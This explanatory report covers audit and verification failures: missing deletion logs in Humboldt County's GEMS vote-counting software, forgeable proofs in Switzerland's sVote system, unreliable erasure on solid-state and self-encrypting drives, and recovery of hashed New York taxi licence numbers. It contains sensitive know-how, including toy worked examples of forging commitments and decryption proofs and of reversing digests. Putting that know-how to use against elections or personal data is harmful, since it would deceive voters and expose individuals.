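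A careful reader could still notice that the four scans add up to 797 ballots. An operator who remembered the jam could account for 200 of the difference from the total, which leaves 197 unexplained. This is much harder after more than two dozen unlogged deletions, because the log and the total would disagree in many places, mostly for innocent reasons, and the loss of Deck 0 would look like one more rescan.

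Kim Alexander, president of the non-profit California Voter Foundation, told Zetter that vendors of paperless voting systems had used audit logs as their top selling point. She said that the vendors and the counties that bought the machines had presented the logs as the fail-safe for any glitch. In a paperless election, a log like this one might have been almost the only evidence investigators had.

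### What certification and the 2007 review had covered

GEMS 1.18.19 had California's approval when Humboldt used it, but the software's incomplete logs and clear buttons both violated federal standards, according to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Debra Bowen Withdraws State Approval of Premier Voting System* (2009). The 1990 federal standards already called for an indestructible record of all system activity related to the vote tally. The 2002 version required systems to record the date and time of normal and abnormal events in a permanent record that nobody could overwrite.

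An October 2009 *Wired* article, reposted by Copswiki, notes that testers use these federal standards to qualify voting systems. The rule was clear, and the software broke it for more than ten years. The most likely explanation is that someone checked that GEMS kept a log and that the entries looked sensible. To find the gap, a tester would have had to delete a deck and then search the log for the deletion.

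California had also commissioned a much deeper examination in 2007, when Secretary of State Debra Bowen ordered a "top-to-bottom review" of the state's voting systems, led by computer scientists from the University of California. The California Secretary of State lists separate teams for documents, source code, accessibility and attempted attacks. Six or seven people read the source code of each system. Government Technology reports that the review took two months and covered three major systems. The Diebold version reviewed was GEMS 1.18.24.

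Humboldt used version 1.18.19. Premier said it had corrected the Deck Zero error in a later version, though Zetter's article does not specify which. If 1.18.24 already included the correction, even a perfect reviewer of that code would not have found the error that Humboldt encountered a year later.

The gap in the logs is harder to explain in this way, because Bales's testimony means that 1.18.24 had it too. The source-code reports attracted attention mainly for what they found about attackers. Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* quotes their warning that one skilled person with brief access to a single machine could spread malicious code to every polling place and to the county's servers. That finding is more alarming than a missing log entry and may have drawn attention away from smaller ones. But the state had also asked the teams that tested the running systems to look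 for threats to accuracy. The state reapproved 1.18.24 with conditions in 2007. Its report of March 2009 did not indicate that the gap affected every version, which suggests that officials had not learned this from the earlier review.

### The workaround and the withdrawal of approval

Premier spokesman Chris Riggall said the company had known about the Deck Zero error for four years, since 2004, and had issued instructions for working around it, according to a local report in the Humboldt County Election Transparency Project's *Archived News Articles*. Premier also said that only three counties nationwide, all in California, combined GEMS version 1.18.19 with the server software for central counting. Finley testified that jurisdictions in Texas and Florida also used 1.18.19. Both claims can be true, because Finley was referring to the version with the clear button, regardless of which server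 software it ran with.

At the hearing, Bales supported withdrawing the state's approval but said the software was only one part of what had gone wrong in Humboldt. Elections depend on "a system of people, processes and technology", he testified, according to a local report reproduced in VotersUnite's *Elections company could face more problems*. There was some evidence for this, since Santa Barbara and San Luis Obispo counties used the same version in the same election and reported no similar losses.

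Still, the workaround wrongly put the burden on operators, who all had to follow it every time through four years of elections and staff changes. When someone forgot, the software gave no warning and the log showed no sign of the mistake. A county that lost ballots this way might easily have believed it had lost none, so the clean record of the other two counties is reassuring only to the extent that somebody there checked the paper.

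The state had the power to ban the software but reportedly learned of the error only when Crnich passed on the volunteers' findings. Bowen responded by sponsoring SB 541, which would require vendors and ballot printers to notify the Secretary of State of previously undisclosed flaws. The bill passed its first committee by three votes to two.

Bowen withdrew approval of GEMS 1.18.19 on 31 March 2009. Under state law, California counties had six months, until 30 September, to stop using it. Humboldt chose a different vendor. The other two counties accepted Premier's offer of a newer version that the state had already approved. The upgrade was a partial remedy at best, since no version at the time of the hearing logged deletions.

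Bowen also hired David Wagner, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped lead the 2007 review, to find out what the logs of every voting system in the state did and did not record. According to the Copswiki article, by October 2009 a newer version of GEMS logged deletions and stopped working if someone shut down the log. The California Secretary of State withdrew certification from all remaining Premier systems in August 2019.

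### Comparing a log with an independent record

Both discoveries in Humboldt came from comparing what GEMS had stored with evidence from outside GEMS, which did not require the source code. The volunteers compared the official total with the paper ballots and found that 197 ballots were missing from the total. *Wired* compared the log with deletions that officials were known to have made and found no entries for them.

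The other source has to be independent of the software. The voters had marked their ballots before any scanner read them, and the volunteers used their own scanner and counting program. If they had recounted the data stored in GEMS, they would have reached the same wrong total. Free Speech For People (2025), a campaign group, calls this kind of comparison between paper ballots and the machines' results a "post-election audit". It reports that computer scientists want votes marked by hand on durable paper and protected against removals, changes and additions. If someone can tamper with the ballots before the second count, a discrepancy no longer shows which record is wrong.

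Two independent records can also miss the same ballots. If a box never reaches either scanner, the two counts will still agree. The North Coast Journal reports that 596 Humboldt ballots turned up late in 2026 and that a court let the county add them to the final results. To catch such a loss, officials would need a record from an earlier stage, such as a count of the envelopes that arrived.

The comparison works for other kinds of log. An auditor of the hospital program described earlier could check its log without knowing how the export tool works, by asking an insurer when it received exported patient files and then looking for those exports in the log. If the insurer received files on 3 March and the log has no export on that day, the export tool probably doesn't write to the log.

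If no independent record exists, an auditor can make one by performing a series of actions and writing each one down, then compare that record with the log. A tester could have scanned three test decks of known size, deleted one, scanned it again, and checked the log and the total. The log would have had no entry for the deletion in any version of GEMS then in use, and in version 1.18.19 the total might have been short by one deck.

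## Swiss voting software that accepted forged proofs

The volunteers in Humboldt County could recount paper ballots, but an internet election has none. Switzerland instead wanted its internet voting software to produce mathematical proofs that nobody had altered the votes. Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* compares checking these proofs to recounting physical ballots. The company issued the statement in March 2019, after researchers showed that its new voting system would accept false proofs.

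Scytl, a firm in Barcelona, wrote the sVote voting software. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016, with approval for up to half of their voters, and Swiss Post, the national postal company, wanted approval to offer version 2.1 to everyone. On 12 March, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) reported in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* that a server could forge the proof that it had shuffled the votes correctly. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern found the same flaw independently. On 25 March, Lewis, Pereira and Teague reported another flaw, in the proof that a server had decrypted the votes correctly.

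### Why votes are shuffled

An internet voting system has to record who has voted, so that nobody votes twice. If officials decrypted the votes in the order they arrived, they could match each vote to a voter. A *mix server* prevents this by changing the order of the encrypted votes and encrypting each one again, so that the same choice appears as a different number. sVote sent the votes through a series of mix servers, each with its own secret order.

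Suppose Anna and Ben vote yes and Carla votes no. A server receives the three encrypted votes and sends out three that look entirely different. A dishonest server could change a yes to a no, and nobody could tell by looking at the encrypted votes. Each server therefore has to publish a *shuffle proof*, which should show that the outgoing votes are the incoming ones in another order, without revealing the order.

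Swiss rules assumed that some of the people running the servers might cheat. Voters or observers had to be able to detect fraud as long as one of four trustees behaved correctly and the printing office did not leak voters' secret codes, according to *Trust in E-Voting* (2018), a set of slides from the Federal Chancellery, which is responsible for the rules.

### A commitment that opens to two values

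The shuffle proof in sVote follows a method that Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth published in 2012. The server first *commits* to its secret order. It then receives a challenge number that it could not predict, and has to give answers that fit both the challenge and the commitment. A commitment hides a value from everyone else, and it should also prevent the sender from changing that value later.

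To commit to a number m, the server picks a random number r and publishes

C = g^m h^r

where g and h are fixed public numbers called *generators*. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. To open the commitment, the server reveals m and r, and anyone can recalculate C. The random r keeps m hidden until then.

The commitment binds the server only if the server doesn't know the number x for which h = g^x. With x, it can rewrite C as g^(m + xr), and any other pair of numbers with the same total m + xr produces the same C. To open C to a different value m', the server takes

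r' = r + (m − m')/x

calculated modulo the group order, which is the number of steps after which the powers of g repeat. Cryptographers call a secret such as x a *trapdoor*.

With a modulus of 23 and g = 2, the powers repeat after 11 steps, because 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1. Let x = 3, so h = 2^3 = 8. The server commits to m = 4 with r = 5 and later wants to claim that it had committed to 9. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 4, since 3 × 4 = 12 leaves 1. So (4 − 9)/3 becomes −5 × 4 = −20, which equals 2 modulo 11, and r' is 5 + 2 = 7. Both openings give the same commitment:

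| Value | Random number | g to the power of the value | h to the power of the random number | Product modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | r = 5 | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| m' = 9 | r' = 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

sVote committed to many numbers at once, with a separate generator for each, but the same reasoning applies.

The shuffle proof has two parts. The first checks that the numbers in the commitment describe a genuine reordering, in which each vote appears once. The second checks that this reordering turns the incoming votes into the outgoing ones. A dishonest mix server could use the trapdoor to open its commitment in two ways, with a genuine reordering for the first part and a false one for the second.

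In an example from Lewis and colleagues, the server knows three of four votes, two for one candidate and one for another. It replaces one of the first candidate's votes with a copy of the second candidate's vote. If the fourth vote is for neither, the second candidate wins, and the proof still passes. The researchers published a forged proof so that others could check this.

That forgery requires the server to know the random numbers voters' computers used to encrypt the votes, for example because the computers leaked them. The researchers described another forgery that doesn't require these numbers but works only if the election was set up in a particular way.

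### How the trapdoor got into the code

Each sVote server generated its own h by picking a random exponent x and calculating g^x. The result looked random, but x was the trapdoor. Security therefore depended on the server erasing x from its memory, and nobody outside could check that it had.

The remedy is to generate h without using x, by a method anyone can repeat. The server can hash a public text, such as the name of the election, and convert the digest into h. In the small example, if the digest is 10, its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. This is the same h as before, but nobody had to choose x to get it. With numbers this small, anyone can still find x = 3 by trial. The modulus in sVote had 2,048 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find x in a group of that size. Everyone who verifies the election must also repeat the calculation of h, because a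 dishonest server could otherwise choose x first and claim to have used the hash.

sVote already contained code that generated h properly. Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, learned this from a statement by Scytl after the flaw became public. They wrote that the code was so convoluted that, as far as they knew, none of the official audits had noticed that the system did not use this part. It was an unattached control. The specification also described the insecure method, so an auditor who compared the code with the specification would have found that they agreed.

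Haines and colleagues looked at several other programs for shuffling votes and found the same insecure method in two prototypes from a project called Stadium. A library from Haenni's university used a safe method for one type of group and an unsafe one for another. In most cases, changing about three lines would have switched a voting system to the unsafe method. The developers of these libraries understood the problem, according to the paper, but people who reused their code might not.

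### The decryption proof

After shuffling the votes, each server used its share of the secret key to remove part of the encryption, and had to prove that it had done this correctly. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *How not to prove your election outcome* that a server could forge this proof as well. They reused the report's title for the later paper with Haines.

In the original form of such a proof, the prover sends some starting values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover calculates an answer that will almost certainly be wrong if the claim is false. People may check an election long after the servers have finished, so the sVote server instead hashed its starting values and used the result as the challenge. This technique, the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, is safe in a system like sVote only if the hash covers the whole claim.

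An encrypted vote in sVote is a pair of numbers, C0 and C1. The server's hash covered its public key, its starting values and a number derived from C1, but left out C0. One of the equations that a verifier checks is

C0^z = B × D^c

where c is the challenge, z is the server's answer, B is a starting value, and D is C1 divided by the vote that the server claims to have found. An honest server has C0 before it calculates c. A dishonest server can calculate c first, because the hash doesn't need C0, and then C0 is the only unknown left in the equation. In the small group used above, if the right-hand side is 3 and z is 5, then C0 = 18 works, since 18^5 leaves 3 when divided by 23. If the hash had included C0, every new choice of C0 would have changed c, and with it the equation the server was trying to solve. The researchers recommended hashing the complete claim in every such proof.

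This forgery again required the random number used to encrypt a voter's choice, and it could only turn the vote into something that was almost certainly nonsense. But an attacker who controlled the server and could tell which votes they opposed could spoil only those. The audit procedure would put the spoiled votes in a file, confirm that they were invalid, and pass. Officials would probably notice, because the system should never have accepted invalid votes. If they believed the proofs were sound, though, they would be unable to explain the invalid votes, and an investigation might expose how some people had voted.

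The same report listed other faults for which the researchers had found no attack. One hash function joined numbers without marking where each one ended, so 31 followed by 7 gave the same digest as 3 followed by 17. The shuffle used another version that appeared to be correct, but many of the other proofs did not.

The hashing flaw also affected the check voters made themselves. Before an election, each voter receives a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible choice. She votes online and compares the code on her screen with the one on the sheet. A wrong code means something has changed her vote. Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome* that a corrupted computer could submit a nonsense vote with a forged proof that it matched the voter's choice. The system would then return the code she expected. Version 1.0, which the four cantons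 were using, had this weakness too.

The later paper describes six attacks, three on the voter's check and three on the count. One works even if every individual proof is sound, because the proofs together do not establish that the vote is valid.

### What earlier reviewers had examined

Before Swiss Post published the code, the government had required a proof that the protocol met its rules, an audit of that proof, and certification by an accredited body. Basin and Capkun (2017) audited the proofs in *Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs* and found five failures to meet the requirements. After Swiss Post and Scytl revised their documents, the two professors concluded in May 2017 that the proofs conformed.

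A security proof of this kind applies to a mathematical model, which can differ from the code. Scytl's 2018 version assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not model how the software generated h. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt the proof's logic, but the code violated its assumption about the shuffle. For decryption, Scytl's security proof described a correct method, while the specification and the code contained the flawed one. Anyone who reviewed only the security proof would have approved a method that the system did not use. Scytl wrote these documents after Basin and Capkun had finished, so their approval in 2017 doesn't show that they overlooked either flaw.

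The public intrusion test, which ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019, did not reveal the flaws either. About 3,200 people took part, according to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). They submitted 173 findings, of which the organisers confirmed 16, all at the lowest level of severity. Meanwhile, people who read the source code had submitted 84 findings, three of them critical. Participants in the test tried to break in from outside, but the forgeries in the count required control of a server, so the failure to break in was no evidence about whether the proofs were sound.

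### The terms for reading the code

Swiss law required the source code to be easy to obtain, free, on the internet, and entitled anyone to examine it and publish studies of it. Swiss Post released the code on 7 February 2019, but only to people who accepted an access agreement. Haines and colleagues quote a condition that nobody could publish a vulnerability within 45 days of the last communication with the owners about it. As worded, each new message would restart the 45 days. Someone who reported a flaw on the day the code appeared could not have published it before 24 March.

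Lewis, Pereira and Teague did not accept the terms and downloaded a copy from an unofficial site. Researchers with official access confirmed that it was authentic. On 22 February Scytl (2019) had announced that it would answer only comments made through the official channel, arguing that nobody could guarantee the integrity of copies kept elsewhere. This concern was reasonable, but the check on the researchers' copy addressed it. Scytl also wrote that the critics had mostly misunderstood the cryptography and that nobody had found a vulnerability in the protocols. The report on the shuffle flaw appeared 18 days later.

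The delay in the agreement is meant to give a company time to repair its software before attackers read about the defect. In *Scytl response to questions on notice*, Campbell (2020) complained to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the researchers had never contacted Scytl directly about either of their March reports, and that the company had received both from a customer. The researchers had, however, agreed with Swiss Post and the Federal Chancellery on when to publish. The Federal Chancellery asked Swiss Post to review and adapt its conditions for access (*Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw*, 2019).

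### How Swiss Post and Scytl replied

Swiss Post accepted that the shuffle flaw was critical, said that Scytl had already corrected it, and argued that an attacker would have needed control of Swiss Post's secured computers and help from several insiders. That is probably true, but the proofs existed to protect voters from attackers with that kind of access and help. The Chancellery acknowledged that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system, but concluded that it did not meet the legal requirements because its proofs could not show whether anyone had manipulated the votes.

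Swiss Post said the flaw had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. On 14 March Scytl rejected this account as a misinterpretation. Lewis (2019) replied that the companies seemed to contradict each other and that neither had given a valid explanation. The unused code for generating h would fit Swiss Post's account of an incomplete repair. If that account is correct, the software would have passed a retest that only looked for the new code. To find the flaw, the tester would have had to check that the shuffle called that code.

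### New South Wales

Scytl had also supplied software for iVote, the internet voting system in the Australian state of New South Wales. iVote opened for a state election on 11 March 2019, the day before the report on the shuffle flaw appeared. iTnews' *NSW Electoral Commission confirms iVote contains critical Scytl crypto defect* reports that the state's Electoral Commission confirmed iVote had the flaw but said it did not affect the election. Campbell, a director of Scytl's Australian company, said that the shuffling took place on computers with no network connection, so only a trusted insider could have exploited the flaw. Scytl delivered a patch on 15 March, eight days before election day.

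More than 230,000 people voted through iVote, according to Scytl's *Source code for 2019 NSW State Election online voting released*. The code was not open to public review at the time. Haines and colleagues argue that without the Swiss publication rule, the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the election. Under the 45-day condition, anyone could still have warned Scytl privately, but voters in New South Wales would not have learned of the flaw before they voted.

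iTnews' *Second flaw found in Swiss e-voting system* (2019) reported that the Commission was confident the decryption flaw was not relevant to iVote. The researchers could not check this in March without the code. The state later let people apply to read it, and 72 of the 74 applicants got access. The only report came from Teague, in September. She showed that someone could also trick iVote's verification, so that valid votes became invalid and were not counted, according to the University of Melbourne's *Report exposes flaw in iVote system used in NSW election*. A Demtech review had also raised a concern about the decryption proof, according to CIO's *NSW Electoral Commission invites scrutiny of iVote source code*.

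Scytl said that because iVote was designed differently, officials would always have detected such a forgery, and nobody could have used it on a large scale. It also said that Teague's report had led to an update of the documentation. But in iTnews' *NSW iVote system may have been vulnerable to voter fraud at election*, Mark Radcliffe, a director at the Commission, said the agency was installing an improved version of the proof that Scytl had supplied. Radcliffe added that a forger would have needed expert knowledge and physical access to the machine, and he was confident that this had not happened. He may well be right, but his argument depends on who could reach the machine, which the proof was meant to make unimportant.

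### Suspension and redesign

On 29 March 2019 Swiss Post withdrew its system from the national vote of 19 May, because the flaw in the voter's check also affected the version already in use. The company ruled out manipulation in earlier votes, arguing that the error would have produced invalid votes, which officials would have noticed when they decrypted them. This argument is sound for ordinary ballots but weaker where voters can write in a name, because a nonsense entry might come from the voter. The Federal Chancellery (2019) also had no indication of manipulation. Six cantons could still use Geneva's separate system, but SwissCommunity's *E-voting currently on hold* later reported that no canton was offering electronic voting.

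The government then hired some of the people who had found the flaws. The Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* lists three independent reviews. Haenni and two colleagues examined how the code implemented the cryptography. Teague and Pereira analysed the protocol and compared the implementation with the specification. The security firm Oneconsult examined Swiss Post's operations. An audit of the mathematical proofs alone would not have covered the code or the operations.

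In autumn 2019 Swiss Post decided to continue without Scytl, and it has since acquired the rights to the code (Swiss Post, *An e-voting system for Switzerland and by Switzerland*). In 2021 it published the core components of a new version and started an open-ended program that pays people who report confirmed vulnerabilities (Swiss Post, *Publications and source code*). It also publishes a list of the serious findings it has confirmed. The law now requires that the source code be permanently public and that people have continuous or repeated opportunities to attack the system (Swiss Post, 2024).

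Commissioned reviews have continued, though some have a narrow scope. Basin (2021), in *Review of Symbolic Proofs for Swiss Post’s Voting System*, used a computer program to check abstract models of the new protocol and found them well made. A 2023 review for the Federal Chancellery covered extensions to these models and expressly excluded the cryptographic proofs. Adamiste (2023), in *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, describes two successive compliance audits by the security firm SCRT. The firm updated its report in November 2023, after Swiss Post fixed a remaining failure to meet the rules.

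Haines also became a reviewer for the Federal Chancellery. In July 2024 he wrote that the specification still did not meet the legal requirement that any program following it must be secure. He also found a gap in the proof that the system keeps votes secret. Another review for the Chancellery, from December 2025, compared the system with the ordinance's requirements one by one. Next to a rule that all data must stay in Switzerland, it noted that Swiss Post keeps the published source code in a repository in the United States.

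## Erased data that outside testers could recover

Outsiders can test some claims of erasure by looking for the data. Researchers who did this found all the data still on a drive that had reported a successful erase, and old keys inside drives that encrypt their contents. A software engineer also recovered taxi drivers' licence numbers from records that New York had tried to anonymise. However, outsiders could not check erasure in Switzerland's sVote system, which was secure only if each server erased a secret number.

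### Why solid-state drives keep old copies

When a program overwrites a file on a hard drive, the new data normally replaces the old. Solid-state drives store data in flash memory, which can't be overwritten in place. Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, tested whether methods for erasing hard drives also worked on solid-state drives.

A flash chip stores data in *pages* and groups them into *blocks* of typically 64 to 256 pages. Writing to a page can turn 1s into 0s, but to turn a 0 back into a 1, the drive has to erase the whole block. To overwrite a page in place, the drive would have to copy the rest of the block elsewhere before erasing it, and flash wears out after a limited number of erasures. The drive therefore writes the new version to an empty page and leaves the old version where it is. A map inside the drive links each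 address the computer uses to the page with the latest version.

Suppose the hospital's computer stores a diagnosis at address 500, and the drive puts it in page 12. Someone then overwrites the diagnosis with zeros. The drive writes the zeros to page 80 and changes its map so that address 500 points to page 80. A program that reads address 500 finds only zeros, but page 12 still contains the diagnosis until the drive erases the block that holds it. Overwriting the file a second time may only write to another page.

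Drives also copy data from page to page when they free up space. Wei and colleagues put 1,000 small files on a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some of them. The drives they tested had 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity, which left room for copies that ordinary programs could not reach.

### What the chips still contained

The researchers filled each drive with a recognisable pattern, in which every 88-byte piece had its own sequence number. They ran an erasure method, took the drive apart and read the flash chips through their pins, which bypassed the drive's map. The sequence numbers showed which data had survived. The reading device cost $1,000 to build, and the researchers estimated that someone with moderate technical skill could build a simpler one for $200.

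Many drives have a built-in erase command, which the drive's own software, its *firmware*, carries out. The researchers tried the standard command on 12 drives:

| Number of drives | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | The command erased the drive reliably |
| 2 | The command worked only if the firmware had recently restarted, and otherwise reported that it had failed |
| 1 | The drive reported success, but all the data remained |
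| 1 | The drive encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check |
| 4 | The drive did not support the command |

The erase command worked on four of the seven drives that the researchers could check. This is a fairer figure than four out of 12, because four of the 12 drives did not report supporting the command. It is still a little uncertain. The researchers note elsewhere that three of the four successful drives also encrypt their data, so they could not judge whether overwriting worked on those three. They do not explain why they could judge the erase command. Perhaps the command left the chips blank, which a tester could see on any drive.

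The drive that falsely reported success still had a working file system, so its manufacturer could have found the defect without a chip reader, by plugging the drive back in after an erase. The fault in the other two drives is easier to miss, because a tester who always restarted the drive before giving the erase command would have seen the command work every time.

Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough to erase it, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes. Seven flash chips also kept all their data after exposure to a magnetic field strong enough to wipe a hard drive.

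Methods for erasing a single file did much worse. None of the 13 published procedures the researchers tried worked every time. In its worst run, a seven-pass procedure from the US Department of Defense left 4.1% of the file. Apple's secure-erase function left 67%. Even 4% of a hospital's database could contain the records of many patients. On another drive, the researchers deleted files, overwrote the free space 100 times, and recovered at least 79% of the deleted data.

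At the time, one US standards body suggested overwriting flash drives, while the US Air Force told people to use the manufacturer's erase procedure. The tests showed that neither method was dependable.

Wei and colleagues proposed a remedy called *scrubbing*, in which the drive changes the remaining 1s in an old page to 0s without erasing the block. Scrubbing caused no errors in chips that store one bit per memory cell. In chips that store two, scrubbing one page always corrupted another, so the drive would have to move the other page's data first. The researchers tried scrubbing on real chips but measured its effect on speed only in a simulated drive.

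These results are from 2011, so the failure rates are weak evidence about drives on sale today. The researchers' more lasting recommendation was that drives let an outsider verify an erase, which the standards of the time did not provide for.

### Why the password must protect the key

Destroying an encrypted drive's key, called *cryptographic erase*, is much faster than erasing the data itself. Samsung says in a security paper that its solid-state drives use cryptographic erase to purge data.

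One drive in the 2011 tests took less than a second to erase itself this way. Wei and colleagues could not confirm that the key was gone, even by taking the drive apart. Given the bugs they had found in ordinary erase commands, they thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would erase keys properly. They suggested destroying the key and then erasing every block, because a tester can at least check the blocks.

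Many drives encrypt everything with a *data key* that they generate and keep inside. The owner can set a password, which should be necessary to obtain the data key. With the toy cipher described earlier, a data key of 3 turns CAB into FDE. Suppose the drive calculates the number 5 from the owner's password, adds it to the data key and stores the total, 8. When the owner enters her password, the drive calculates 5 again and subtracts it from 8 to get the data key. A thief who takes the drive apart finds only 8 and FDE. A data key protected this way is *cryptographically bound* to the password.

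A drive with a faulty design stores the encryption key itself, together with a digest of the password. When someone enters a password, the drive compares its digest with the stored one and uses the key if they match. The owner would not notice the flaw, because the drive still accepts only the right password. But the password plays no part in decrypting the data, so anyone who gains control of the firmware can skip the comparison and read the data using what is already stored on the drive.

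Binding also lets the owner change her password without re-encrypting all the data. If the new password gives 11, the drive stores 14, and the data remains FDE. But the old 8 may survive in a flash page, just as an old version of a file can. Someone who finds it and knows the old password can still calculate the data key. If the owner had used the drive without a password, the leftover copy might be the unprotected 3. Destroying the 14 would then not erase the data, because a usable copy of the data key would remain.

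### Tests of nine self-encrypting drives

In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel examined nine drive models from three manufacturers for these faults. They wanted to know whether someone with a locked, switched-off drive could read it without the password. They released their first results in November 2018 and the full paper in 2019.

Manufacturers do not usually publish how their drives handle keys. The researchers mostly worked this out from the firmware, which they downloaded as updates or extracted from the drives. On several models they could also use a debugging connection on the circuit board to watch and change the firmware as it ran.

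| Drive | Link between password and data key | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | None | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | Present, but the drive could also keep copies of a key that needed no secret password | Compromised |
| Sandisk X600 | Present, but the drive kept a similar copy in all configurations except one | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Depends on the security mode | Depends |
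| Samsung 950 PRO | Depends on the security mode, but few owners were likely to use the weak one | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3 and T5 (portable) | None | Compromised |

The MX100 compared a digest of the password with a stored one and made no further use of the password. The newer MX300 used the password to unlock the data key, through an intermediate key. But the researchers recorded which functions the firmware called while BitLocker, the disk encryption feature in Windows, was setting up the drive, and found that the firmware also stored copies of the intermediate key protected by an all-zero password. A reviewer who followed only the path from the owner's password to the data would have found a sound design, because finding the defect required looking for every other stored copy of the key.

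The researchers had no firmware to read for the Samsung T5, so they compared the drive's stored key information before and after setting a password. When they restored one 16-byte piece of the old version, the drive unlocked, which showed that the data key did not depend on the password. They did not develop a complete attack on this model.

The researchers also recovered old key copies from the Samsung 840 EVO. About once in 20 updates, the drive wrote its key information to a new place and left the old version behind. The leftover copy disappeared after roughly a week of ordinary office use, so Meijer and van Gastel called this risk "mostly theoretical". Samsung told them that the 850 EVO and later models stored the information in a fixed place. They could not confirm this because they had been unable to find that part of the 850 EVO's firmware.

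The risk could last longer on the Sandisk X600. An old copy of the key information was likely to remain for a long time after a password change, because nothing in normal use made the drive remove it. If an owner changed her password because a colleague had learned it, that colleague might still have been able to access her data.

Meijer and van Gastel describe these problems as affecting roughly 60% of the market. That figure is the three manufacturers' combined share of solid-state drives sold from 2014 to 2018, not the share of drives with a flaw, which cannot be determined from nine models.

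The researchers partly blame the standards. The older one, ATA Security, included a password only to control access, and manufacturers later reused it for encryption. The newer one, TCG Opal, requires encryption but must also support several passwords for several areas of the disk, and it came without an example program for manufacturers to follow. The compliance tests check only whether a drive responds correctly to commands. A drive whose password has no link to the data key can pass, because it accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one.

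### What the manufacturers and Microsoft did

The researchers first informed the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which helped them contact the companies. Crucial and Samsung learned of the flaws in early 2018. Western Digital, the company behind Sandisk, learned of them in December, after the researchers made new findings.

Samsung (2018) advised owners of its internal drives to install encryption software and offered new firmware for its portable drives. The CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018) reports that Western Digital released an update for the X600. The center received no statement from Micron, which makes Crucial's drives, but TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* reports that Crucial had released corrected firmware for every affected model. Seagate told the center that its drives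 were safe and that independent laboratories had certified them. The study included no Seagate drives.

The flaws also affected people who thought Windows was encrypting their data. By default, BitLocker used a drive's own encryption if the drive offered it, instead of encrypting in software. Microsoft's *Guidance for configuring BitLocker to enforce software encryption* (2018) explained how administrators could require software encryption. Windows checked this setting only when someone turned BitLocker on, so for a drive already in use, the administrator had to turn BitLocker off, wait for the drive to decrypt, and turn BitLocker back on.

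Microsoft said in its guidance that nobody needed to reformat the drive or reinstall programs. But in a statement included in the CERT Coordination Center's note, Microsoft said that only a complete new installation, with reformatting, would be enough. An administrator who read both could reasonably have been unsure whether to reformat.

Microsoft's *September 24, 2019—KB4516059 (OS Build 15063.2078)* (2019) announced that BitLocker would now use software encryption by default for newly encrypted drives, but gave no reason. Existing drives kept the type of encryption they had. An office that had encrypted its laptops in 2017 could therefore install the update and still depend entirely on the drives' built-in encryption.

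Re-encrypting an old drive may also leave some earlier versions of the data in the spare flash, by the logic of the 2011 study, because the drive writes the newly encrypted data to other pages. Only the drive's own encryption would protect those earlier versions.

### Taxi numbers behind a digest

The people who released New York's taxi records replaced each identifying number with its digest, presumably because nobody can run the calculation backwards. But someone who can list every possible number can recover the originals by calculating all the digests and looking for matches.

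The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission released the records in response to a Freedom of Information request. They covered more than 173 million trips, with the time and place of each pick-up and drop-off. The commission had used MD5, an older hash function, to disguise the driver's licence number and the taxi's medallion number, which is painted on the car. Each driver had the same code throughout, so researchers could follow a driver's work over time without seeing the licence number.

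A Reddit user noticed that one driver seemed to be doing an implausible amount of business. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, recognised the driver's code as the MD5 digest of the single character 0. The busy driver was probably a data error, but the code showed Pandurangan how the commission had disguised the numbers, and he realised that he could recover them all.

Medallion numbers follow three patterns:

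| Pattern | Possible numbers |
|---|---|
| Digit, letter, two digits | 10 × 26 × 100 = 26,000 |
| Two letters, three digits | 26 × 26 × 1,000 = 676,000 |
| Three letters, three digits | 26 × 26 × 26 × 1,000 = 17,576,000 |

That makes about 18 million. Pandurangan used a slightly rougher formula and got 19 million, and he estimated another 3 million possible licence numbers. His computer calculated all 22 million digests in less than two minutes. About ten computers replaced the codes in the whole dataset in less than an hour. Public lists linked licence numbers to names, so anyone could have worked out a driver's income or guessed where the driver lived.

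SHA-256 has far more possible digests than MD5, but using it would not have prevented this, because there would still be only 22 million numbers to try. Phone numbers are not much safer. A ten-digit number has 10 billion possible values, so a computer that calculates one billion digests a second can try them all in ten seconds. Pandurangan's computer, at about 180,000 a second, would take roughly 15 hours.

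Pandurangan suggested giving each licence and medallion a random code. The commission could then destroy the list that linked the codes to the real numbers. He also suggested encrypting each number with a secret key. This would prevent outsiders from trying all the numbers, but anyone who obtained the key could decrypt them.

Even with random codes, the records would still have included times and places. Someone who saw a neighbour get into a taxi outside her house at 8:15 could look for a trip that began there at that time and find out where she went. Pandurangan added a note to his article acknowledging that there were other ways to identify people.

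US regulators have repeatedly warned companies about this use of digests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives its position in the title of *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024) quotes the agency's warning that digests "can still be used to identify users".

### Personal data in AI audit logs

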